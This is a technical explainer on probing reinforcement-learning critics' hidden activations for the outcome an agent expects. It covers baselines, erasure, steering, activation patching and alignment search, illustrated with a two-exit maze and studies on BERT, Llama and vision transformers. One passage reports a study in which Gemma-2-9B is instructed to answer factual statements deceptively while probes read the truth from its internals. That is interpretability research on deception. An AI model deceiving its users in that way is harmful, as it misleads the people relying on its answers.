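# Probing a critic's hidden states for the outcome the agent expects

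## What a critic computes and what a probe can read from it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents contain a critic, a neural network or part of one that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its present state onward. The estimate is a single number, but the reward it predicts will come from some outcome, such as reaching a particular exit of a maze or winning a game. Several groups of researchers have tried to recover that outcome from the critic's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce its output. They usually use a probe, a small model that they fit to predict a chosen label from the activations.

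### The number and the training behind it

At each step the agent's policy, a rule that maps states to actions, picks an action, and the environment answers with a new observation and a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward. Most agents weight later rewards less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t is

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

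The critic approximates the value function V(s). This function gives the expected return from state s, which is the average return over all the ways the episode could continue under the agent's policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 ten steps later adds about 0.60 to the value. The value depends on the policy, so it changes when the policy changes, even if the maze stays the same. Because the value is an average, a value of 0.5 may mean a certain reward of 0.5 or a 50% chance of a reward of 1.

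In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes two ways of training such an estimate. Monte Carlo estimation waits until the episode ends, then moves V(s) towards the return the agent received. Temporal-difference learning updates after a single step, moving V(s) towards r(t) + γ·V(s′), where s′ is the next state. This is called bootstrapping because the target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state. Monte Carlo targets vary a lot because each one sums many random rewards, while bootstrapped targets vary less but can make a neural network diverge. Many agents combine the two methods. They add up n real rewards and use the critic's estimate for the rest, or they average over all choices of n with a parameter λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the Monte Carlo target, and setting it to 0 gives the one-step target.

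MuZero, a game-playing agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, trains its value estimate on the final result in board games and on discounted rewards in other tasks, according to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). For those other tasks, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) writes the target as n observed rewards plus γⁿ times a value estimate from MuZero's tree search. The difference matters for probing because a critic trained on final results has the outcome itself as its training label, while a maze critic is trained only on amounts of reward, with no label for the corner they came from.

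In an actor-critic agent, the actor (the policy network) and the critic often share a trunk, a stack of layers that turns the observation into features. A small policy head then computes action probabilities from these features, and a small value head computes the value. Training adjusts the trunk for both heads, so a probe on a shared trunk can succeed by reading something that only the policy head uses.

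Other designers give the critic its own network. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) does so on the grounds that predicting return requires details of the particular task, and that a policy that shares them overfits to them. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of separation on agents in Procgen, a set of procedurally generated video games. The separate critic's features carried 35% more information than the shared features about which training level the agent was in, and 48% less about which action had led from one state to the next. The same probe may therefore give different results on a shared critic and a separate one, even if both estimate value equally well.

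### One number, several possible outcomes

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a single value omits the size and timing of the expected rewards. A drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points, or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the upward route has a value of 3.26, all from the last step, and the downward route has a value of 3.52, the sum of 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 from its four coins. If the chest were worth about 4.33 points, the two routes would have the same value.

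Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, turn the same observation into a proof. In their example, two routes from the start state lead to a reward of 2, and both first moves have a value of 2, so nobody can infer from the value which route the agent expects to follow. They conclude that it is impossible to recover this kind of explanation from a conventional agent after training. The proof supports a narrower conclusion, because its agent is a table of values with no hidden activations. A neural critic computes its output from many activations, which may differ between the two routes even when the output is the same. They need not differ, because expected reward is a sum over possible outcomes, and a network can learn to estimate the sum from features of the state without computing the terms.

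One way around the problem is to train the agent to represent the terms explicitly. Towers and colleagues retrain the estimator to output the next N expected rewards separately, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by time step and by type of reward. Yau and colleagues learn a map of expected future states alongside the values. The map provably agrees with the values in the tabular case, but they acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, so the map might describe a different future from the one behind the agent's value estimate. A probe leaves the critic unchanged but may find nothing.

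The outcome to probe for depends on where the reward comes from. In the cases below, it takes one of four forms, and a maze can illustrate each.

| Outcome | Example in a maze | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Goal location | Which of two corners the agent will reach | Category |
| Item and its count | How many keys it will pick up before it leaves | Number |
| Distance to reward | How many steps remain until the next reward | Number |
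| Game result | Whether it escapes a pursuer or loses | Category |

### Making and scoring a probe

The researcher first freezes the agent's weights and lets it play many episodes while a script stores the activations of one chosen layer at every step. The researcher then labels the states. For example, every state in an episode that ended in the north-east corner gets the label "north-east", or a state gets the label 12 if the reward came twelve steps later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the simplest probe, a linear probe, as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, W and b are the weights that the probe learns, and g turns the result into probabilities if the label is a category or leaves it unchanged if the label is a number. A nonlinear probe replaces W with one or more hidden layers.

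The probe's score has to come from episodes it has not seen. Holding out single states is not enough, because neighbouring states in an episode look almost alike and usually share an outcome. A probe can therefore get a held-out state right by memorising its neighbour.

Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this procedure to image encoders for nine Atari games. The encoders had learned without rewards and were not critics, but later studies of critics need the same procedure. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe for categories, to predict whether a reward occurs in the current frame. Each probing run used 100,000 frames, four fifths for fitting and one fifth for scoring. They regard the task as close to predicting a value with a very small discount factor. We can therefore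 learn little from it about more distant rewards, which are the main reason to probe a critic.

The choice of score depends on the type of label. For yes-or-no labels, accuracy is the share of states for which the probe gives the right answer. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If rewards occur in 5% of states, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. F1 corrects for this by combining precision P, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases that it finds. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), so a probe that always answers "no" scores 0. For counts and distances, the usual score is R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the mean. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that does only as well as guessing the mean has an R² of 0, and a worse probe has a negative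 R².

### What to compare the score with

A probe can score well even when the critic's layers add nothing to what is already in the observation. For example, if the cheese is in plain view and the agent always walks to it, a probe on the raw pixels may predict the goal as well as a probe on the activations. An input baseline tests for this by training the same probe on the observation instead of the activations, with the same labels. If the probe is linear, beating this baseline is weaker evidence that the critic has learned to represent the goal. Linear models do poorly on raw pixels, and even layers with random weights can make the goal easier for them to predict. Barez and colleagues therefore also recommend comparing against probes on random representations.

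The value-only baseline predicts the outcome using only the critic's output value. In a maze where the agent is sure to reach a single reward of 1 in d steps, that value is γᵈ, so the distance is d = ln V / ln γ. With γ = 0.95, a value of 0.60 means ten steps. A distance probe will therefore do well on any competent critic in such a maze, even one that represents only the value. The same is true of a probe for game results when the critic was trained on wins and losses. A maze with equal rewards in two equally distant corners is a much better test, because the value-only baseline does no better than chance at predicting which corner the agent will reach.

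A third check is whether the probe is simply memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They called the gap between real and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

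In a maze, the counterpart of the word is whatever recurs from episode to episode, such as the layout or the agent's square. A control could assign each layout a random corner and test how well the probe learns the pairing. The step number also needs a control, because later states are closer to the reward regardless of what the critic computes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models, where a state's position in a chain of written reasoning partly predicts its label. One of its controls gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among those states. For an agent, step number could replace position. For counts and distances, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) provides a suitable score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's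 error to the error on randomly permuted labels.

On a control task, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, although the method had appeared highly selective in its other tests. It explains that activations can still help a probe learn random labels, because the random pairing becomes easy to learn if the activations clearly identify the word. A critic's activations might identify the agent's square just as clearly, and even a small probe would then do well on the control. Selectivity is perhaps best used as a warning that a probe is too large, not as a measure of how much a critic represents.

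If a linear probe beats its baselines, a weighted sum of activations can recover the outcome, and the network's next layer could compute that sum too. If only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the outcome can be computed from the activations, but the probe may be doing the computing. For example, if the activations encode the positions of the walls, the cheese and the agent, a large enough probe could compute the shortest path and report distances that the critic never computed. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple for the way the network stores it. Even a high probe score doesn't show that the critic uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the critic's value estimate responds.

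### Seen, happened, expected

A probe's label could stand for three things. Suppose the cheese was always in the north-east corner during training. The label could be the cheese's current position on the screen, the corner where the agent later collected its reward, or the corner whose reward the critic's value represents, which is what the critic expected in the statistical sense. In an ordinary training episode all three are north-east, so a perfectly accurate probe could be tracking any of them.

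Mazes with two pieces of cheese make it possible to separate what is on the screen from what happened and what the critic expected, provided that the agent does not always choose the same piece. Separating what happened from what the critic expected is harder. Suppose the critic's implicit forecast is correct, so that at some fork it gives the left corner a probability of 70% and the agent ends up there in 70% of episodes. With enough data, a probe trained on what happened will approach the frequency of each outcome given the activations. If the activations carry the forecast, that frequency is also 70%, and a probe that reads the forecast cannot be distinguished from one that makes its own by any score on these states. Chance differences between single episodes and the forecast do not help, because the activations cannot predict them.

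The two labels differ systematically only when the forecast is wrong, either because the agent learned badly or because the environment has changed since training. Yau and colleagues show the first case in blackjack. They trained an agent on a small, fixed store of past games. Its learned map of expected states overestimated how often drawing another card would make it go bust, so it stopped drawing early. Labels taken from its real games would not have shown this mistaken expectation.

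In the second case, the cheese is moved to the south-west corner after training. The agent may still head north-east, with the value rising along the way and collapsing when it arrives and finds nothing. The critic therefore predicts a reward in the north-east, even though the screen shows the cheese in the south-west and no reward follows. A probe that outputs "north-east" here is not reading the cheese's position, but it may be reading the policy's route, which also leads north-east, especially if the policy and critic share a trunk. The rising value is the evidence that the critic expects a reward there. If the value had stayed flat, the same probe output would have shown only where the agent was going, and nothing about the reward the critic predicted.

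## How to test whether a critic uses what a probe reads

A critic uses the outcome a probe reads if changing how the network represents that outcome changes the critic's value estimate as the new outcome implies. The correct change in value is easy to calculate in a small invented maze.

### Two exits with the same value

The maze has an exit A that pays 10 and an exit B that pays 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of a state is

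V = reward × 0.9^distance

where the distance is the number of steps to the exit the agent will take. Three steps from A, the value is 10 × 0.729 = 7.29. Two steps from B, it is 9 × 0.81 = 7.29.

The values must be equal because otherwise the value alone can reveal the exit. Two steps from A the value is 8.1, and two steps from B it is 7.29, so answering "A" whenever the value is above 7.7 is always right for these two states. A probe could use the same rule in any layer that carries the value. Steering along the probe's direction would then change the critic's output, because that direction represents the value. This would look like proof that the critic uses the exit, even though the probe had found only the critic's value estimate.

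The value-only baseline performs at chance on states with matched values. Since 10 × 0.9 = 9, every state on the way to A has the same value as a state that is one step closer to B than the first is to A, which gives pairs at 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and so on. A real critic will rarely output exactly the same number twice, so researchers would have to group states into narrow value bands and score the probe within each band. Even with matched values, a probe that can read both the value and the distance could identify the exit indirectly, by dividing V by 0.9^distance to get the reward.

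### Why the last hidden layer is the wrong place to test

Suppose the critic's last hidden layer has two activations. They are (7.29, 0) in the state three steps from A and (0, 7.29) in the state two steps from B, and the value head adds them. A linear probe along the direction (1, −1) subtracts the second activation from the first. It outputs +7.29 for A and −7.29 for B, so the sign of its output correctly identifies the outcome in both states.

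The obvious test is to erase this direction. For a probe direction w and activations h, Barez and colleagues give the formula

h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

In the state near A, h·w is 7.29 and |w|² is 2, so erasure subtracts 3.645 × (1, −1) and leaves (3.645, 3.645). It leaves the same vector in the state near B. No probe can now distinguish the two states, but the value is still 3.645 + 3.645 = 7.29.

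The critic may still use the exit, even though the erasure left the value unchanged. A linear value head computes V = u·h + b, where h is the vector of activations and u holds the head's weights, here (1, 1). Adding a vector δ to the activations changes the value by u·δ, which is zero for any multiple of (1, −1). The erasure adds only such a multiple, so it could not have changed the value, whatever the earlier layers did. Those layers may have converted the exit into its reward and passed on the result, or they may never have used the exit.

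A different probe would have given the opposite result. A probe along the direction (1, 0) reads only the first activation, which is 7.29 near A and 0 near B, so it also decodes the label perfectly. Erasing its direction turns (7.29, 0) into (0, 0), and the value near A drops to 0. Whether erasure changes the value depends on the angle between the probe's direction and the head's weights, which a researcher can calculate without running the critic. A linear value head reads only the component along its weights, so tests of use belong in earlier layers, where the activations still pass through more of the network before reaching the head.

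### Switching the exit in an earlier layer

Suppose a critic stores the identity of the exit in one activation of an earlier layer and the distance to it in another. Later layers look up the reward for that exit and discount it by the distance. We can call this the exit-reading critic. Two steps from B, it outputs 7.29. If a researcher switches the identity from B to A and leaves the distance at 2, the value should rise to 10 × 0.81 = 8.1.

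A sign-reading critic's layer holds the same two activations and a third one, the reward posted on a sign above the exit. Later layers discount the posted reward and ignore the exit's identity, so the same switch from B to A leaves the value at 7.29. Before the switch, the two critics' outputs are identical, because both give the correct value in every state. A probe for the exit would also be perfect on both.

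The size of the change matters as much as whether the value changed at all. If the value had gone to 7.5 or 12, the edit would have disturbed the critic's computation without making it value the state as one that leads to A.

### Erasure

Nobody knows in advance which activations in a trained network encode the exit, so erasure removes every direction along which a linear probe can find the label. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text around them, uses what a probe reads. They fitted a linear classifier, removed the directions it relied on, and fitted a new classifier to what was left. They repeated this until the latest classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label.

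Removing many directions can harm a network even if none of them matters for the label, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In another control, they gave the network the erased label as an explicit input and retrained the layers that follow the erasure. If accuracy recovered, they concluded that losing the label was enough to explain the damage.

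BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly. The table gives its accuracy after the researchers erased grammatical and other labels from its final layer while leaving the word itself visible in the input.

| Erased label | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
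| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The evidence of use is clearest for part of speech, because erasing it lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 4. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, since removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much as erasing the relations. The probe identified phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing, but erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six labels in the experiment, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (p = 0.87).

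But BERT's final layer has the same weakness as the maze critic's last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries earlier, and tested this by erasing labels from one layer at a time while hiding the word BERT had to predict. Erasing phrase starts had the most effect in layers 5 and 7, although the loss was small, and erasing phrase ends had the most effect in layer 6.

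Later layers can rebuild a label that was erased in an early layer. With the word visible, the researchers erased part of speech from each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on the layers after the erasure lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and a neural network can compute the label again from what remains. In the maze, a critic might recover the exit from the agent's position and its planned moves. Barez and colleagues add that a network may keep redundant copies, or reach the same output by another pathway. An unchanged value is therefore weak evidence that the critic doesn't use the exit.

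Erasing the exit can also change the critic's value when the critic never read the exit's identity. In the sign-reading critic, a posted reward of 10 always means exit A and a posted reward of 9 always means exit B. Erasing until no classifier can predict the exit therefore also erases the posted reward, which changes the value. The control with the returned label would not reveal this, because the retrained layers could learn which reward belongs to each exit and restore the correct value. The researcher would have to vary the posted rewards between episodes, so that the same exit sometimes gives a reward of 9 and sometimes 10.

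### Steering and patching

Erasure also leaves the critic in a state with no exit, which has no correct value. Steering instead moves the activations towards a particular outcome, using h̃ = h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. According to Barez and colleagues, v can be the weight vector of a linear probe or the difference between the mean activations for two outcomes. If the exit-reading critic stores A as +1 and B as −1, adding 2 to that activation turns B into A and raises the value from 7.29 to 8.1. Adding 10 would give +9, which the network never produces in the maze, so we would learn little from its output. Researchers have made such edits in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and have steered maze agents with a fixed offset.

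Activation patching doesn't require choosing α, because it copies activations from another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y, stores the sum in some location, and then adds z. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation in that location with the one from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

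Geiger and colleagues then give the weights of an addition network for which the hypothesis is false although a probe supports it. The network has three hidden activations:

- h₁ = x + y
- h₂ = x + y + z
- h₃ = z

The output weights are (0, 1, 0), so the output is h₂ alone. On (1, 2, 3), the hidden activations are (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. A probe can read x + y perfectly from h₁ and z perfectly from h₃. Replacing the 3 in h₁ with the 9 from (4, 5, 6) leaves the output at 6. This follows from the zero weight on h₁, not from a poor probe or too little data. The sign-reading critic likewise encodes the exit's identity without using it.

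Matched states are good for testing a probe but bad for patching a whole layer, because they have the same value. Suppose a researcher copies the whole earlier layer from the state three steps from A into the state two steps from B. The exit-reading critic now has exit A at distance 3, but its value is still 7.29 because the effects of the new exit and the new distance cancel out. It helps to use activations from a state with a different value, such as the one four steps from A, which has a value of 6.56. The table shows what each patch should do in the state two steps from B, where both critics begin at 7.29.

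| Activations copied from the state four steps from A | Exit-reading critic | Sign-reading critic |
|---|---|---|
| Exit identity only | 8.10 | 7.29 |
| Distance only | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Exit identity and distance | 6.56 | 5.90 |

The exit-identity patch is especially informative because the critic's output rises to 8.1 even though the patched activation comes from a state with a lower value. If the patch had carried over that lower value, the output would have fallen to 6.56.

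To copy only the exit identity in a real network, a researcher can replace the hidden state's component along a probe's direction v with the same component from a source state, leaving the rest unchanged. For a unit vector v, the patched state is h̃ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v. The test then depends on how well v represents the exit identity and on whether the researcher picked the right layer and location.

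Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to the right layer in a vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and carries a vector of activations, called a token, for each patch through its layers. Another token, CLS, gathers information from the others and produces the prediction. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer network to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on synthetic images, and it reached 100% accuracy on held-out images. They then made pairs of images, such as a square with a rectangle, which the network counts as 2, and the same image without the rectangle, which it counts as 1. At each layer, they copied tokens from the network's run on one image into its run on the other. Separately, they trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens.

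In early layers, patching the rectangle's token into the image without a rectangle changed the answer from 1 to 2. In middle layers, patching the square's token also did this, even though both images contained the square. The square's token must have carried something about the other shape, yet probes predicted the count only weakly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes on shape tokens exceeded 90% accuracy, but patching these tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang report the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

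The comparison somewhat favors patching, because a probe had to choose among ten counts while a patch only had to change the answer from one count to another. A patch also replaces everything in a token, not just the count. Some further tests do suggest that the middle-layer tokens hold only rough information about the count. When the researchers removed two squares from an image with three shapes, patching in the rectangle's token from the full image raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. In a critic, then, the layer with the best probe for the exit may be one from which later layers no longer read it. A researcher who tests only that layer could miss the layers where information about the exit affects the critic's output.

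### Finding a direction by its effect

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that has the right effect when patched, without starting from a probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. In the maze, a researcher would start by hypothesizing that the exit sets the reward, and that the reward and the distance set the value. For each pair of states, the hypothesis implies a target value, such as 8.1 for the state two steps from B with its exit switched to A. The search picks a direction, patches the component along it from one state to the other, and compares the critic's value with the target. It repeats this over many pairs, adjusting the direction by gradient descent to reduce the error while the critic's weights stay fixed.

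A variable may need more than one direction, so the general method learns a rotation of the whole layer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as splitting the activations into one subspace for each variable and another for everything irrelevant to the hypothesis. The researcher has to find the size of each subspace by trial and error, unless they use the variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which learns it. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines as the similarity between the outputs of the network and of the hypothesis after the same intervention. A score of 1 means that the outputs match on every intervention. For a critic, the natural choice would be the mean squared error of the value.

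Even with a perfect score, it can be unclear what the direction represents. *Finding Alignments* reports a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether one word entails another, but its closer analysis showed that the representation was made up of the identities of the two words. Similarly, a direction that seems to represent the exit in the maze might turn out to represent the size of the reward. The search also has to stay simple, because Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex map can align any network, even one with random weights, with a hypothesis. For this reason, it is worth also running the search on an untrained critic and scoring it on pairs of states that were not used in the search.

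Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used alignment search to check directions from two kinds of linear probe for numbers. An ordinary least-squares probe minimises the squared error and nothing else. A ridge probe adds a penalty λ on the size of its weights. If v is one of the principal components of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another, the probe's weight on v is

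w = cov(v, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov(v, f) is the covariance of the activation along v with the label f, σ² is the variance along v, and n is the number of examples. With λ = 0 this is the least-squares weight. For example, suppose that one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the distance to the exit, and that a nearly constant direction has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.01.

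Such a probe can decode well and still be useless for steering. If it has a weight of 10, a nudge of 0.1 changes its reading by 1, but the network may hardly react to that small a change. Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a four-layer transformer that predicts the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. To predict optimally, it has to track the probability of each state, and the researchers could calculate the correct output for any change to these probabilities. The second was the language model Llama-2-7B, which had to complete the birth years of 8,000 people born in the 20th century. The researchers swapped two people's components along a direction and compared each predicted decade with the birth decade of the person whose component was swapped in.

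| Network and direction | Probe error | Error after intervention | Angle to alignment-search direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
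| Llama-2-7B, alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe had the lowest probe error but the worst result under intervention. In Llama, intervening with it gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. Testing the probes on new examples revealed the problem in Llama, where the error of a least-squares probe rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's barely changed. The same test did not reveal it in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe still had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data, even though its direction had no effect.

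The ridge probes did well partly because Emneby and colleagues chose λ by the error after intervention and reported that error on the same data. But they had only about a dozen ridge probes to choose from, each fitted without any intervention, so it is striking that one came so close to the direction from alignment search. In Llama, even the best directions only halved the error. The result matters for critics because researchers often use linear regression to probe for numbers such as distances and item counts. If a least-squares direction for distance fails to change the value, the problem may be the probe. It certainly was in Llama, since other directions for the same label changed the answer.

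### Which parts of a probe direction matter

A probe's direction may also mix parts that the network uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split such a direction into parts in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, while a linear probe on layer 20 read whether each statement was true. Erasing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses something along it.

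Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each vector of activations as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed direction dᵢ multiplied by a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most features on any given input. If w is the probe's weight vector, the probe's reading is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ). They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

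They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed, averaging over five runs.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest effect on the output, by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Chosen by alignment and strength together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
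| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Editing the features most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as much as editing the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. One reason is that a feature can align closely with the probe but be inactive on most statements. When the researchers took the strength of each feature into account, editing 16 features changed almost as many answers as erasing the whole direction. All the answers were still a valid "True" or "False", so the edits probably hadn't just broken the model.

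When Tiwari and colleagues selected features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the features high in both rankings had a smaller advantage. Removing them changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the same number of features high only in the probe's ranking. The study also covers mainly one model, one layer and one task. The same approach would suit a critic, with the value replacing the preference for "True". It could show, for instance, that an exit probe combines a feature for the exit's reward, which changes the value, with one for the colour of its door, which doesn't.

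### What else the edit changes

All of these tests assume that the edit changes only the outcome. In the two-exit maze, switching the exit from B to A at distance 2 should give 8.1. But if the edit shortens the distance from 2 to 1 without switching the exit, the value is also 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so the result matches the prediction even though the exit didn't change. If the edit switches the exit but also lengthens the distance to 3, the value stays at 7.29, and a critic that uses the exit appears not to use it.

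Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure such errors. They train separate validation probes on data that the intervention's probe has not seen, and apply them before and after the edit. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target label. It is 1 − δ, where δ is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) between the validation probe's output after the edit and the intended output. If the validation probe gives exit A a probability of 0.9 after an edit meant to switch the label to A, completeness is 0.9.

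Selectivity, which here differs from Hewitt and Liang's term, measures how little the edit changed another label. It is 1 − δ/m, where δ is now the shift in that label's probabilities and m is the largest shift possible. Suppose a probe for distance gives probabilities of 0.8 for two steps and 0.2 for three steps before the edit, and 0.4 and 0.6 after it. The shift is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.5. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4 = 0.64.

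One study tested six methods for editing activations on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target label was the number of the subject (singular or plural), and the label that should stay the same was the number of the nearer noun. In the final layer, erasure by repeated projection had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but pushes the activations across to the opposite label, had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Nonlinear methods that follow a probe's gradient were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was best in layers 10 to 12.

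Canby and colleagues explain the poor result for erasure by noting that "boy" can become "boys", but every English noun has a number. The erased activations correspond to no sentence, so a validation probe trained on real sentences may fail on them, and the low completeness could be partly a measurement error. This is another reason to switch a critic's expected exit where possible rather than erase it, since every state in the maze leads to A or B.

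*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that more powerful edits may change the target label more completely but also do more collateral damage, and a researcher then can't tell which of the two changed the output. In the BERT test, one of the gradient methods had a completeness of 0.89 but a selectivity of only 0.40. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores to two other language models, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for its own method. Selectivity still covers only the labels that someone thought to measure. In the maze, a researcher would catch the shortened path only if they had trained a distance probe.

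### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. *Addressing divergent representations* found that common interventions often do this. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) builds on that work by distinguishing harmless departures from pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the predicted output by a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

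The sign-reading critic shows how this can happen. Suppose its layer holds the exit's identity e, which is +1 for A and −1 for B and which later layers don't use. The layer also holds an activation z, and later layers add 0.81·z to the value. Normally this adds nothing, because z is 0 in every state of the maze. A researcher now patches along the direction halfway between e and z. The pair (e, z) is (1, 0) in any state that leads to A and (−1, 0) in the state two steps from B. Copying the component along this direction from the first state to the second adds (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The value rises by 0.81, from 7.29 to 8.1, as it would in a critic that reads the exit.

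Emneby and colleagues tried to limit this risk by copying only values that a direction takes on real inputs. The maze example shows that this precaution isn't always enough. The component along the patched direction is exactly what it would be in a state near A, yet the separate activation z has a value that never occurs. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites Makelov and colleagues for a constructed case of a hidden pathway, and Wu and colleagues for a discussion of how often such cases arise in practice. Alignment search seems particularly vulnerable to such cases because it selects directions for their effect, and the direction in the maze example would count as a success.

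Testing at several distances would expose the false pathway in the maze. Four steps from B, the value is 5.90, and switching the exit to A should raise it to 6.56, but the patch through z still adds 0.81 and gives 6.71. The researcher could also check whether each activation stays within its range in ordinary episodes, which would identify z. Detecting a false pathway is harder in a real network, because a patched state can combine activations in an unusual way even when each one is in its normal range, and nobody has a list of the pathways the network normally uses.

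## Critics with their own network: Procgen games and Pong

A critic with its own network is the easiest kind to interpret because its hidden layers feed only the value head. If a probe finds an outcome in those layers, the policy head can't be the reason it is there. Researchers have examined such critics in video games, models of animal learning and language model training, but few have probed for a named outcome.

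### Four measures of what the features carry

Garcin and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on 200 levels of each of Procgen's 16 games. Some agents had a shared trunk and others had two separate networks. The researchers then examined the features z, the activations that enter the policy head or the value head. Instead of fitting probes, they estimated the mutual information between the features and other quantities. For two variables X and Y, this is

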